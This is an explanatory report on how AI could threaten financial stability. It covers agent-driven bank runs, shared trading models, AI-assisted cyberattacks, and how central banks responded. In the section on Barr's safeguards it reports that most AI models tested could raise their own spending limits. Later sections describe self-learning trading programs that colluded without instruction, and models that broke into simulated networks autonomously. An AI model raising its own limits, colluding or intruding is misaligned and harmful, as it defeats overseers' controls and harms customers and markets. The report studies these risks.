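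JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold about $1.6 trillion of deposits that pay no interest, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Paying 3.3 percent on all these deposits would cost the three banks about $53 billion a year. The true cost would be lower because businesses and households need to keep some money ready for wages and bills.

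For a smaller bank, the change could remove all its profit. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of deposits that cost it 0.1 percent and lends the money at 5.5 percent. It earns $550 million a year, pays depositors $10 million and has $400 million of other costs, including bad loans. If it has to pay 4 percent to keep half of its deposits, the accounts change like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
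| Interest from loans | $550 million | $550 million |
| Interest to depositors | $10 million | $205 million |
| Other costs | $400 million | $400 million |
| Profit or loss | $140 million | −$55 million |

The bank's customers gain the $195 million that it loses. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, argues that lenders can no longer profit from customers' inertia, and many customers would welcome that. The bank can charge more for new loans, but it cannot raise the rates on old fixed-rate ones.

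If an agent moves $20,000 from a large bank to an online one, total deposits in the banking system stay the same. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money*, therefore argues that agents threaten banks' profits long before they threaten deposits. Apollo also has an interest in the subject, since it competes with banks for borrowers and, through Athene's annuities, for savers.

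The slow danger can still make a fast run more likely. When interest rates rise, banks lose money on long-term bonds but earn more from deposits that pay almost no interest, which offsets some of the loss. Itamar Drechsler and colleagues explain in *Banking on Uninsured Deposits* (2023) that this offset works only if depositors stay. If agents moved the money as soon as rates rose, banks would lose the offset just when they needed it, and uninsured depositors would have more reason to run.

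### Technical hurdles and inertia

In *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, Crosman (2026) gives two reasons Muse or another agent is unlikely to sweep up consumers' deposits any time soon: technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. The article appeared on 1 October, before Barr's speech, and responded to the debate Slok had started. Its objections fit Slok's scenario better than Barr's.

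The technical hurdles grew that month, when JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Schwab all said within one week that outside agents could not move customers' money. Customers can still let approved software read their balances. According to JRJ, Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that neither the bank nor the customer controls these agents, so it is unclear who would be liable if something went wrong. JPMorgan blocks any agent that tries to log in with a customer's details.

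For now, this is a strong answer to Barr for the largest banks' retail customers, because an agent that can't move money can't empty an account. But banks can block only the agents they detect, and they may not detect one that logs in as the customer. An agent that can only read balances could also speed up a run by alerting its owner. A million alerts in the same minute, each with a link to the transfer page, would remove much of the delay, though customers would still have to make the transfers themselves.

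The barriers may not last either. Bank of America is writing liability rules with the companies that develop agents. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving spare cash, which would keep the customer but probably raise the cost of the deposit. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the issue to test consumer protection law. A court might not let a bank refuse instructions from an agent that its customer has authorized. Refusing them during a run would also look a lot like refusing to pay.

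Most people have ignored savings accounts with higher rates for years, even though they could open one with a few taps, which is a good reason to doubt that households will move quickly for better rates. PYMNTS found that 37 percent of "AI power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances, but that group is small and enthusiastic. Using AI for a budget is also different from letting it move money, and consumers in the same research wanted an agent to ask before it completed a purchase.

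But an owner has to make an effort only once, to set up the agent. After that, inertia keeps the agent in charge. A day after Crosman's article, Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, also in American Banker, concluded that Slok may be premature, but not by much.

Depositors' inertia is a weaker objection to Barr's scenario, because people who ignore a better interest rate for years may still withdraw their money within the hour if they think they could lose it, as Silicon Valley Bank's customers did.

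### Deposit insurance and transfer limits

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. In the Diamond–Dybvig example, if the government guarantees that anyone who waits will get the promised $1.88, a depositor who doesn't need the money has no reason to withdraw early, no matter how many others do. More than 99 percent of US deposit accounts are below the insurance limit. An AI agent that accounted for deposit insurance would leave an insured balance in place during a panic, when its owner might withdraw it.

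The risk comes from uninsured deposits, which reached nearly 47 percent of all domestic deposits in 2021, the highest share in more than 70 years. The Board found in November that banks rely on them much less than at the 2022 peak. This is one of the better responses to Barr's warning, because a bank with fewer uninsured deposits loses less cash in a run, whether people or agents start it. However, the finding describes banks in general, and a run can happen at a single bank where the share is still high. Silicon Valley Bank's share was 94 percent, about twice the national figure.

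Agents could also reduce the risk of bank runs. A company with $2 million in one account could have an agent spread the money across eight banks to keep each balance within the deposit insurance limit. Specialised services already do this for large depositors, and agents might make the service cheap enough for small businesses.

Transfer limits slow withdrawals by households. A family with $400,000 in a bank that lets customers send $10,000 a day online would need 15 days to move the uninsured $150,000, with or without an agent. Companies usually have much higher limits. FedNow, the Fed's instant payment system, runs day and night and allows payments of up to $10 million each. The Fed's main system for large payments allows larger transfers but closes at weekends, which gives the authorities time to act. In 2023 they used a weekend to guarantee all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits before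 markets opened on Monday.

Insurance and transfer limits make a thirty-minute run by households very unlikely, but they do much less to stop a run by companies that let software manage their cash.

### Barr's safeguards

Barr said AI in finance can succeed in the long term only with guardrails. He proposed several, which mainly address the agents that banks have already found in customers' accounts.

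The first checks come before any money moves. Strict authentication would let a bank identify the agent and the customer it was acting for. The customer would also have to approve specific actions, so an agent with general permission to "manage my savings" would still have to ask before sending $30,000 to a new account.

Technical controls would limit what an agent can do, whatever it decides. A bank could give it read-only access, or let it make payments only up to a set amount. The agent must not be able to change these controls itself. WCBM reports that nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on Circle's cryptocurrency wallets, though it gives no details of the test.

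Barr also wants AI agents to be constrained by both rules and values. A rule such as "never move more than $5,000 a day" is easy to check, but rules can't cover every situation. Values are general aims, such as acting in the customer's interest. They can guide an agent where no rule applies, but a bank would find it hard to verify that the agent follows them.

These measures would do a lot against fraud and mistakes, but their effect on runs is less certain. Asking for consent would bring back some human delay, but customers tapping "yes" on their phones could still empty a bank in a day, as customers did in 2023. Giving agents good values might not help either, because an agent that serves its customer faithfully should withdraw an uninsured deposit during a run, when those who wait may lose money. An agent could therefore behave well by its owner's standards and still contribute to a run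 that harms customers as a group.

Stopping a run would require measures that apply to the whole bank. Anand and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, automatic pauses when too many investors leave. Diamond and Dybvig analysed a similar idea, in which the bank in their model stops paying after the first 20 people. Everyone else then knows that $75 is still invested and that they will each get $1.88 by waiting, so they have no reason to rush.

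A real bank doesn't know how many customers need their money that day. A pause that stopped a panic could also stop a company from paying its staff, which was one of the start-ups' main fears in 2023. If agents could tell a pause was coming, they would have a reason to withdraw money before it began. US banks usually reserve the right to demand seven days' notice for withdrawals from savings accounts, but they hardly ever use it because it would signal that they were short of cash.

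## Similar trading models and AI-driven cyberattacks

Barr also warned in Milan that AI could destabilise securities trading and help attackers break into financial firms. The surveyed contacts shared the concern about cyberattacks. The ECB published special features on both subjects that week: *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026) on 16 November and *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) on 18 November. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because researchers have tested how well AI models can break into computer networks, while few firms yet let generative AI trade on its own.

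### Why firms that share a model might sell together

According to EconoTimes, Barr argued that firms could interpret news in the same way and place the same trades if they relied on the small number of advanced AI models, which draw on overlapping data. A flaw in one model, or false information planted for it to find, could mislead many firms at once.

Suppose 20 funds each ask an AI model whether a news report is a reason to sell, and each model has a 5 percent chance of wrongly answering yes. On average, one fund sells by mistake, however many models there are. But the chance of a mass sale depends heavily on how many funds share a model:

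| Models in use | Average number of funds that sell by mistake | Chance that at least ten sell |
|---|---|---|
| 20, one for each fund | 1 | Less than one in 80 million |
| Four, each shared by five funds | 1 | 1.4 percent |
| One, shared by all | 1 | 5 percent |

The calculation assumes that different models' errors are independent. If the models were trained on much of the same data, the risk in the middle row would be closer to the risk in the last row.

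In August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares with similar statistical models lost heavily over three days, although nothing in the news explained it. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo argued in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more large funds had probably sold their holdings quickly, which pushed prices against other funds with the same positions and forced them to sell too. Many of the losses reversed on the fourth day.

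In an earlier review, the ECB wrote that if many institutions used AI to choose investments but relied on a few providers, supply and demand for assets "may be distorted systematically" (quoted in Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*). Its new feature on AI adoption found that shared technology could expose firms to the same risks even when they used it for different tasks, such as credit scoring and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, if a model overrated retailers, a bank might lend to them too freely while a fund bought too many of their bonds. Both would lose money if the retailers defaulted.

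Barr said that generative AI, the kind that produces text and code, was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. There is therefore little evidence from real markets on whether his scenario would happen.

### The Board's calmer view in November 2025

A year earlier, the Federal Reserve had discussed many of the same dangers in a box on AI and algorithmic trading, the use of computer programs to carry out predefined strategies. After reviewing research and talking to market participants, it found that most firms were using AI to improve existing methods. The newest AI models suit only some trading decisions because they are slower than traditional algorithms, which apply simple rules in billionths of a second.

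The Fed thought AI might even make trading more varied. Two simple algorithms that both sell after a 3 percent price drop will always sell together, but two AI models that also analyze company reports and many other facts might react differently to the same drop. The Fed added that similar trading by traditional algorithms had not necessarily harmed markets in the past.

Barr and the box differ mainly in emphasis. The box stressed that traders have strong reasons to be different, since a strategy tends to make less money when everyone uses it, while Barr stressed how few models they have to choose from. The Fed had also noted this problem, saying that the cost of developing a model could push firms towards outside suppliers. But it expected cheaper access to AI to bring in smaller firms and individual investors, which could make markets more diverse.

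Both could be right, because two funds can rent the same model but give it different data and instructions. It matters how similar their trades would still be, but neither the box nor the reports of Barr's speech include a measurement. The box is a year old and AI has improved quickly since, but Barr's remark about autonomous trading suggests that the box's description of how firms use AI was still broadly accurate.

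Barr was also concerned about collusion and market manipulation, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). For example, a program that learns by trial and error might learn to move a price in its favour by placing orders and cancelling them before they are filled. Regulators might struggle to detect this or prove intent. The Fed raised the same concern in its box, but noted that large exchanges already use machine learning to look for manipulation and that newer AI could help investigators interpret what they find.

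Many exchanges also have circuit breakers that pause trading after large price moves. The Fed said these can help if exchanges use them at the same time across related markets. If only the stock market pauses, traders may sell stock futures instead. A pause gives people time to notice that several models have made the same mistake. It would help less in a slow sell-off in which shared models kept selling the same investment for weeks.

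### Experiments with AI traders

When the Fed suggested that AI could make trading more varied, it cited Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). Hansen and Lee repeated earlier laboratory experiments on herding, using language models in place of human traders.

A simplified example shows what such experiments test. A share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal odds, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. The first trader gets a good hint and buys. The price rises from $50 to $70, since the purchase reveals the hint. The second trader gets a bad hint. The two hints cancel out:

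chance that the share is worth $100 = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 50 percent

The share is therefore worth $50 to the second trader, who should sell at $70. Buying just because the first trader bought would be herding and would lose $20 on average.

Hansen and Lee found that the language models made more rational choices than people had, relying mostly on their own hints. Markets with more AI advice might therefore have fewer bubbles. However, the models could also herd when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit and herding was the rational choice.

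The experiment does not settle Barr's question, because each trader had a separate hint. In Barr's scenario, the shared model in effect gives every trader the same hint. If that hint is wrong, traders who follow their own hints will all make the same mistake.

In *LLM agents do not replicate human market traders* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues had language models play a trading game that often produces bubbles and crashes when people play it. The models kept the price close to the asset's true value and produced only small bubbles, but their strategies varied less than people's did. These results suggest that AI traders could make ordinary days calmer and still leave the market exposed to a mistake they all make.

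In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which self-learning programs traded. The programs learned to earn more by trading less aggressively against one another, although nobody had instructed them to cooperate and they could not communicate. This collusion makes prices less informative and leaves fewer buyers and sellers ready to trade.

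The Fed's box gave two reasons to expect less collusion in real markets. Programs are unlikely to collude if they learn in different ways, and a trader can make large profits by competing hard while the others hold back. The first reason is weaker if firms get their AI from the same supplier.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) makes a theoretical argument that AI could make markets harder to understand. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think and react, while people may be unable to predict the agents, so investors would find it harder to tell why a price had moved. He suggests keeping markets separate enough that people could still run some of them if the AI-driven ones failed.

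All of this evidence is indirect. The experiments show how particular models behave in simple markets, and Brunnermeier's paper is an argument about what might happen. None of them estimates how likely AI is to cause a crash.

### How an attack on one firm could stop payments elsewhere

A cyberattack on a bank can also affect firms that were not attacked, through interrupted operations, financial links and lost confidence, according to the ECB feature on cyber risk, as reported in EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

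Suppose a bank normally sends and receives $10 billion of payments a day. Attackers shut down its systems, so it can't send anything, but payments from other banks keep arriving. By evening, $10 billion that should have moved on is stuck there. A second bank was expecting $2 billion of it to pay its own customers' bills. That bank has sound loans and enough capital, but it is short of cash and delays its payments. Other banks see the delays and hold on to their own money in case they run short too.

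Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee modelled a cyberattack on the system that banks use for large payments in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), a New York Fed staff report. If an attack stopped any one of the five most active US banks from sending payments, it would significantly affect 38 percent of the network on average. If banks then hoarded cash, the payments that failed to go through could exceed two and a half times the country's daily GDP. These estimates come from a model based on the actual pattern of payments between banks.

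Central banks can limit the damage by lending to banks that are short of cash. In the example, a loan of $2 billion would let the second bank pay its customers' bills. Lending helps the bank under attack less if its records are damaged, because nobody can be sure how much each customer has. The authorities would need to restore correct records before the bank could safely reopen.

A cyberattack could start a deposit run even if nothing was stolen, because customers who can't see their balances may fear that their money is gone and withdraw it as soon as the bank reopens. The fear could also spread to customers of other banks, especially if those banks use the same software.

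That is one reason regulators worry about shared suppliers. If 50 banks run their payments on one company's software, attackers can disrupt all of them by breaking into that company. The ECB warned in its review of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". Journal du Net's *La BCE plaide pour une coopération accrue face aux cyberattaques* (2026) reports that the ECB was particularly concerned about euro-area banks' dependence on a few US suppliers of critical computer services. Using the same AI provider adds another shared dependency, though a large provider may have better security than a small bank could afford.

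In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world, showing how quickly a problem at one supplier can spread. The crash was an accident, and most firms recovered within days, but an attacker might also damage backups or strike again during the recovery.

A smaller test came in November 2023, when a ransomware attack hit the US brokerage arm of ICBC, a Chinese state-owned bank. (Ransomware locks a victim's computers until the victim pays.) The attack disrupted settlement of some US government bond trades, but the market kept working. Such cases show that the financial system can cope with the loss of one moderately important firm. They are weaker evidence that it could cope with the loss of a very large bank or a supplier that many banks share.

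### What AI could do for attackers by December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported its latest results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's much smaller and weakly defended test network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

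This is direct evidence of the models' ability, and stronger because the designers had secured the network. But it doesn't show that the same models would succeed against a large bank. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A bank has staff and software watching for intruders, and many more systems for an attacker to understand.

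The ECB feature examined how quickly such abilities spread. On simpler cybersecurity tests, Chinese models matched Mythos four months after its release. At that point, only the most advanced models could pass harder tests. Chinese models are generally much cheaper than US ones, and users can often download and modify them, so a developer can't easily cut off someone who misuses them. The most capable attackers may therefore have only a short lead over everyone else.

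Cheap AI could also widen the range of attackers. According to Journal du Net, ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić said at a press conference that new models make non-state groups better at hacking. States may hold back for geopolitical reasons, such as fear of retaliation, but criminal gangs might not. Barr said AI agents might also exploit weaknesses without anyone intending them to.

AI also gives banks less time to fix a weakness after someone discovers it, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats*. A bank that takes 30 days to test and install a software update is fairly safe if attackers need 60 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, but exposed for four weeks if they need only two days. Installing updates without testing them would be faster but could cause a failure like the one in July 2024.

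ECB supervisors found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92 percent of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. This is good evidence that European banks have room to improve, though a deficiency can be much less serious than a flaw that lets attackers in, and the figures do not cover US banks.

EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026) reports that the ECB found a considerable increase in publicly disclosed attacks in recent years. Some of the rise may be because the database the ECB used for its cyber feature began including more kinds of incident in February 2023. The database also omits many financially motivated ransomware attacks, and recent attacks may not appear in it for some time. The ECB therefore can't use these records to show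 how much AI has added to attacks on banks.

European authorities have acted without waiting for that evidence. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, called these AI developments a source of systemic risk. It told operators of payment and settlement systems to review their defences, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). ECB President Christine Lagarde said in November that the combination of AI and cyber threats was the worry that kept her awake.

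### Whether defenders can keep up

Banks and software companies can use the same AI models as attackers to find weaknesses first. A software company can use a model to check all of its code, while an outside attacker may see only part of it. Once the company fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against customers who have installed the update.

OpenAI said European cyber agencies had already used its models to find software vulnerabilities, and that NATO used up to 300 billion tokens a month in cybersecurity work with the company, according to EconoTimes. (Tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes.) The figure indicates heavy use but does not measure how many attacks were prevented, and it comes from the company selling the service. AI can also help banks notice unusual activity on their networks, a benefit the ECB recognised in its earlier review.

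The ECB nevertheless expects attackers to have the advantage at least in the near term, mainly because defence costs more. An attacker can try a cheap model on many banks and needs only one success, while a bank has to protect every important system and may need the most expensive models to do it. Banks must also follow rules on AI use and get approval for major changes, which takes time. Limited access to models can also hinder defence. Anthropic initially restricted access to Mythos, which made misuse harder but also kept it from some defenders.

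Banco de España, Spain's central bank, concluded that banks and authorities may need to rethink at least part of their cybersecurity strategies if hacking tools advance sharply again. *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) covers quantum computing as well as AI.

Part of the European Banking Authority's advice, according to EconoTimes, is to plan for attacks that succeed. It recommended that banks detect and contain attacks sooner, share information about them, and improve their ability to recover. It also recommended tests in which specialists imitate real attackers. Fast recovery matters especially for payments. If the bank in the earlier example recovered within four hours, the others might manage with a loan until the evening. If it took four days, they would have to find the missing money each day, and many more customers would hear about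 the attack.

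## How the warnings were received

Many news reports made the survey and Barr's speech sound more certain than they were. Other Fed officials and two European central banks shared much of the concern about AI financing, though some were more reassuring about banks.

### Headlines about the survey

Some reports attributed the views of the survey's 23 contacts to the Fed itself. Whitehead (2026), in *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* on the news site iAfrica, left out the contacts and wrote that the Fed had "identified AI as the leading threat to American financial stability". Zengin Okay (2026), in *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, first attributes to the Fed the view that AI stood out among the risks, but correctly attributes it to the survey's participants in the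 next few paragraphs.

The mistake matters because Fed supervisors see confidential information about banks' loans. If the Fed had ranked AI first, investors could reasonably have concluded that it had found something they couldn't see. The ranking came from 23 market professionals, so it doesn't support that conclusion.

CNBC reported on the survey but misstated what it measured. *What the Fed's AI risk survey means for investors* (Owen, 2026), an explainer on the website Pickuma, gives CNBC's headline as "AI risks are the biggest threat to the financial system, Fed survey finds". The explainer itself notes that the survey's 87 percent figure counts mentions of AI and does not measure how likely or how large the problem is.

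The Chinese portal Sina carried a more misleading article, *美联储为啥突然把AI热潮列为金融稳定头号风险？* (roughly, "Why did the Fed suddenly name the AI boom the top stability risk?", 2026). According to a notice at the end, AI generated the text from public information. The article describes the survey as covering policymakers, community groups and people in the markets, but the 23 contacts surveyed all worked in finance. The Board consults the wider group when it chooses which near-term risks to examine. The article also presents tighter monetary policy as the Fed's way of cooling expectations about AI, but the officials who favoured higher interest rates that month were worried about inflation.

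Other outlets' headlines attributed the concern about AI to a Fed survey rather than to the Fed itself. 信報財經新聞 reported that 87 percent of the survey's respondents had cited AI as a salient risk. The Greek site Newpost's *Έρευνα Fed: Η AI ανησυχεί περισσότερο από μια διόρθωση των αγορών* (2026) also credited the survey, and reported that the Fed's report did not show an immediate threat to financial stability.

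### Headlines about Barr's speech

Barr titled the Milan speech "some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence", and few headlines were as cautious. The EconoTimes headline attributed the warning about bank runs to the Fed, although the article named Barr and described the views as his own.

The cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported that agents could "trigger" bank runs. Barr had said they could "accelerate" withdrawals in periods of stress, which assumes that something else has already gone wrong. "Trigger" exaggerates this but has some basis, because Barr also said agents might react to signs of instability on their own. If enough of them reacted to a false signal, they could start a run at a healthy bank.

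Bloomberg stayed closer to the speech, writing on the social network X that agents "could speed destabilizing stampedes out of banks" and naming Barr as the source. WCBM, a Baltimore radio station, reproduced a story from the news site Townhall whose headline made the danger sound as if it had already arrived. The story itself quoted Barr at length, and the quotations showed which parts were about the future.

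The same story connected Barr's warning to cryptocurrency companies, which are building systems that let agents pay for things without waiting for a person. Agents had made more than 138 million transactions through one of these systems, Coinbase's x402. This is evidence that software can already move money by itself on a large scale. But the payments may be tiny, and their number doesn't show how agents would treat a bank deposit in a crisis.

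### Warsh's three scenarios

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, spoke at a conference on productivity and jobs in San Francisco on the same day as Barr. He said the Board's staff had begun to use simplified economic models to work out what AI might do to the economy. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes three results:

| Scenario | Economic growth | Jobs |
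|---|---|---|
| Widely shared gains | Persistently above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
| Disruption | Above its long-run average | Automation raises unemployment above the level consistent with full employment |
| Disappointment | A slowdown after AI returns and share prices fall | A more notable rise in unemployment |

Warsh called the Fed staff's AI contingencies "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026). He added that the most accurate scenario was probably one the staff had not drawn up.

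The third scenario resembles the Board's account of how a fall in AI profits could spread through the economy. The second could also cause financial trouble, since people who lose their jobs may stop repaying car loans and mortgages even while the economy grows.

None of the three matches the telecoms boom, in which the technology succeeded but many lenders lost money. A growth scenario therefore can't show whether the loans are safe.

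Neither Pringle nor Inquisitr gives figures for share prices or bank losses like those in the Fed's stress test. If the staff later used the disappointment scenario in a stress test, the Fed could estimate losses on data-centre loans as well as the effect on unemployment.

Warsh mentioned one danger outside the three scenarios, that AI strengthens everyone, including people who want to do harm. For that reason, the Fed was also thinking about weaknesses in critical infrastructure. That concern overlaps with the contacts' worries about cyberattacks.

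The speech was more cautious than Warsh's earlier ones. He had previously argued that AI could make the economy efficient enough to grow quickly without adding to inflation, which might let the Fed lower interest rates. This time he spent longer on the possible harm, Rugaber (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. The change is more telling because Warsh had been optimistic about AI than it would have been from a long-standing critic.

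Warsh did not discuss inflation, although it had just risen and many other Fed officials partly blamed data centre construction. Builders compete with other businesses for electricity, equipment and skilled workers, which can push up prices years before AI lowers production costs.

### Bowman's warning and bank supervision

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had warned about AI financing on 10 November, three days before the report came out. She said that AI companies' revenue did not yet cover the cost of running their current models and data centres and developing new ones, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). She warned that if returns stayed too low, share prices could fall sharply and households could cut their spending. Like Barr and the Board, she presented this as a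 risk, not a prediction.

Bowman's account of circular financing and of large companies' support for weaker borrowers was also close to the Board's. She said these connections made it hard for a lender to judge whether the firms it dealt with could pay.

But Bowman was more reassuring about who would bear the losses. The largest banks, life insurers, pension funds, private credit firms and mutual funds all had some exposure, but she said most were well capitalised and had stable funding. That supports the Board's view that banks are resilient, though a few insurers or funds could still be weak.

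Bowman said AI-related borrowing would exceed $800 billion in 2026, including corporate bonds, private credit and project finance. Barr used the same number for the total recorded debt of the seven largest AI firms, including borrowing from earlier years, so the two figures are easy to confuse. Bowman's figure is plausible for a single year, because the Board's average of $68 billion a month for public deals comes to $816 billion over 12 months, even without private loans. EconoTimes then says that leases, contracts and guarantees could be more than three times "that debt". This ratio fits the seven firms' recorded debt better, so EconoTimes may have combined the two measures.

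Bowman and Barr have disagreed about how much capital banks should hold, so their agreement about AI financing suggests that both sides of the Fed's debates on regulation share the concern. The two officials rely on the same staff, however, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figures.

On 25 November, Bowman called for supervisors to act faster on the risks they find. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks* (2026) reports that she used Silicon Valley Bank as an example. Supervisors had identified the bank's weaknesses before it failed in 2023 but had not dealt with them in time.

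The speech was about bank supervision in general and did not announce a new rule for data-centre lending or AI agents. But its main point applies to Barr's scenario. If a run could take half an hour, supervisors would have to fix a bank's weaknesses beforehand, because they would have little chance after the run began.

### How the European Central Bank and the Bank of England compared

The ECB published its *Financial Stability Review* five days after the Fed's report, and the Bank of England published its own report on 26 November. Both central banks agreed with the Board that AI companies were borrowing more, that some of the financing was circular, and that outsiders could not easily see who was exposed.

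The ECB attributed the opacity partly to AI companies' stakes in one another and their promises to buy from and finance each other. These ties make it hard to tell how many separate risks an investor has taken. A fund that owns shares in a chipmaker, bonds from a cloud company and a loan to a data-centre developer might appear to have spread its money across three businesses. If all three depend on the same AI developer, the fund could lose money on all of them at once.

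The ECB was less worried about banks' direct losses. It judged that euro-area banks did not have material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but could still suffer through their links with funds and other non-bank firms. The Fed found that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the Fed's total includes utilities and very profitable technology companies, and most of the AI companies and their lenders are American.

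European investors are also buying more of this debt directly. Part of the ECB's review discussed the growing presence of large technology companies in the euro bond market. A European pension fund can therefore lend to an American cloud company without exchange-rate risk, and losses on US data centres could reach European savers.

The review also has a special feature on very large initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies sell shares to the public for the first time. This subject was not prominent in coverage of the Fed's report. Index funds buy the shares in their index regardless of price, so savers who own these funds could acquire shares in an expensive AI company soon after it listed. ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić noted that past surges in IPOs had often come near market peaks. This is a reason for caution but is little help in predicting a fall, because a surge can last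 for some time before prices turn.

The Bank of England described the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It went further than the Fed in explaining how this had changed the danger, saying that closer connections across the global financial system had made trouble in one area more likely to spread to another. It also said that rising interest rates and government debt added to the risk of several weaknesses causing harm at the same time.

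A government bond sell-off, for example, could raise borrowing costs for data-centre developers just as doubts about AI profits made lenders more cautious.

The Bank of England's assessment sounds more alarming than the Board's moderate grade for borrowing, but that grade covers only how much US businesses and households owe. The Bank was describing how connections between financial firms and markets around the world had changed since its July report.

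The Bank of England also reported that investors had repeatedly changed their minds about future AI profits since July, which contributed to price swings, and that existing weaknesses in the financial system had made some market moves larger. Its market contacts suggested that selling by indebted hedge funds had helped push up French government bond yields. But little of this trouble had spread between markets, and the UK financial system had coped. These were fairly small tests compared with a collapse in AI shares.

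The Bank of England's concern about AI agents was broader than Barr's. It pointed to recent incidents that showed how difficult it is to control both single agents and groups of them, and said progress in AI was making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. This was the view of its Financial Policy Committee, which has legal powers to act on such risks, whereas Barr's speech gave the opinion of one governor.

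The three central banks agree, so the concern about financing is unlikely to come from one institution's unusual reading of the evidence. Their agreement is weaker support for any particular figure, because they share many of the same sources.

### Gomes's complaint that the Fed did not know who was paying

In August the economist Joao Gomes had argued that the Fed was paying too much attention to AI's effect on inflation and too little to how companies were financing the boom. In *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, Gomes (2026) called for better data on private lending, the links between borrowers and lenders, and who would bear the losses, as well as better models of how those losses could spread.

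The $3 trillion in his title comes from a Morgan Stanley projection of worldwide investment in AI infrastructure through 2028, of which companies would need to raise about $1.5 trillion from outside investors. The projection is unrelated to the Board's figure for unrecorded commitments.

The November report provides some of the data Gomes requested. It gives totals for public debt, unrecorded commitments and the largest banks' exposure, and lists the kinds of investors that hold the riskier debt. But it does not give the amount each kind holds or a total for private credit.

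Work on models has progressed less. The Board described in general terms how losses could spread, and Warsh's staff are estimating what might happen to growth and jobs. Gomes was asking for a more detailed model that would follow a loss from a failed tenant to its landlord, the landlord's lenders and the banks that lend to them. It would need data on individual loans, much of which private lenders do not publish.

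Gomes did not want the Fed to slow the boom by raising interest rates. In the mid-1990s, unemployment fell below the level policymakers thought the economy could sustain, and some Fed officials wanted higher rates. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, largely resisted because he suspected productivity was growing faster than the Fed assumed in its models. Unemployment kept falling and inflation stayed low. Gomes worried that the productivity lost when companies never invest does not show up in the statistics, as excessive inflation eventually does.

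That argument supports patience about inflation but is less reassuring about debt. The late 1990s also produced the telecoms boom, and its lenders suffered heavy losses when it ended. Gomes acknowledged this danger, so he wanted the Fed to give financial stability as much weight as prices and employment, and at times more.

### Technology firms, banks and politicians

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle did not immediately respond when Fortune asked them about the Board's findings. That was within four days of publication, so the lack of an immediate response is not evidence that they accepted or rejected the figures. Nvidia, the seventh company, had already defended its investments and guarantees as low-risk.

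At Warsh's conference in San Francisco, technology executives described major productivity gains from AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's economic impact (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and could lose money if new rules slowed them down.

Productivity gains matter to the Board's analysis because customers who save money with AI will probably keep paying for it, but these gains do not guarantee that lenders are repaid. If AI saves a law firm $1 million a year and competition between AI companies cuts the firm's AI bill to $50,000, the firm and its clients get most of the benefit. The data centre's owner still has to repay a loan that may have been based on a much larger bill.

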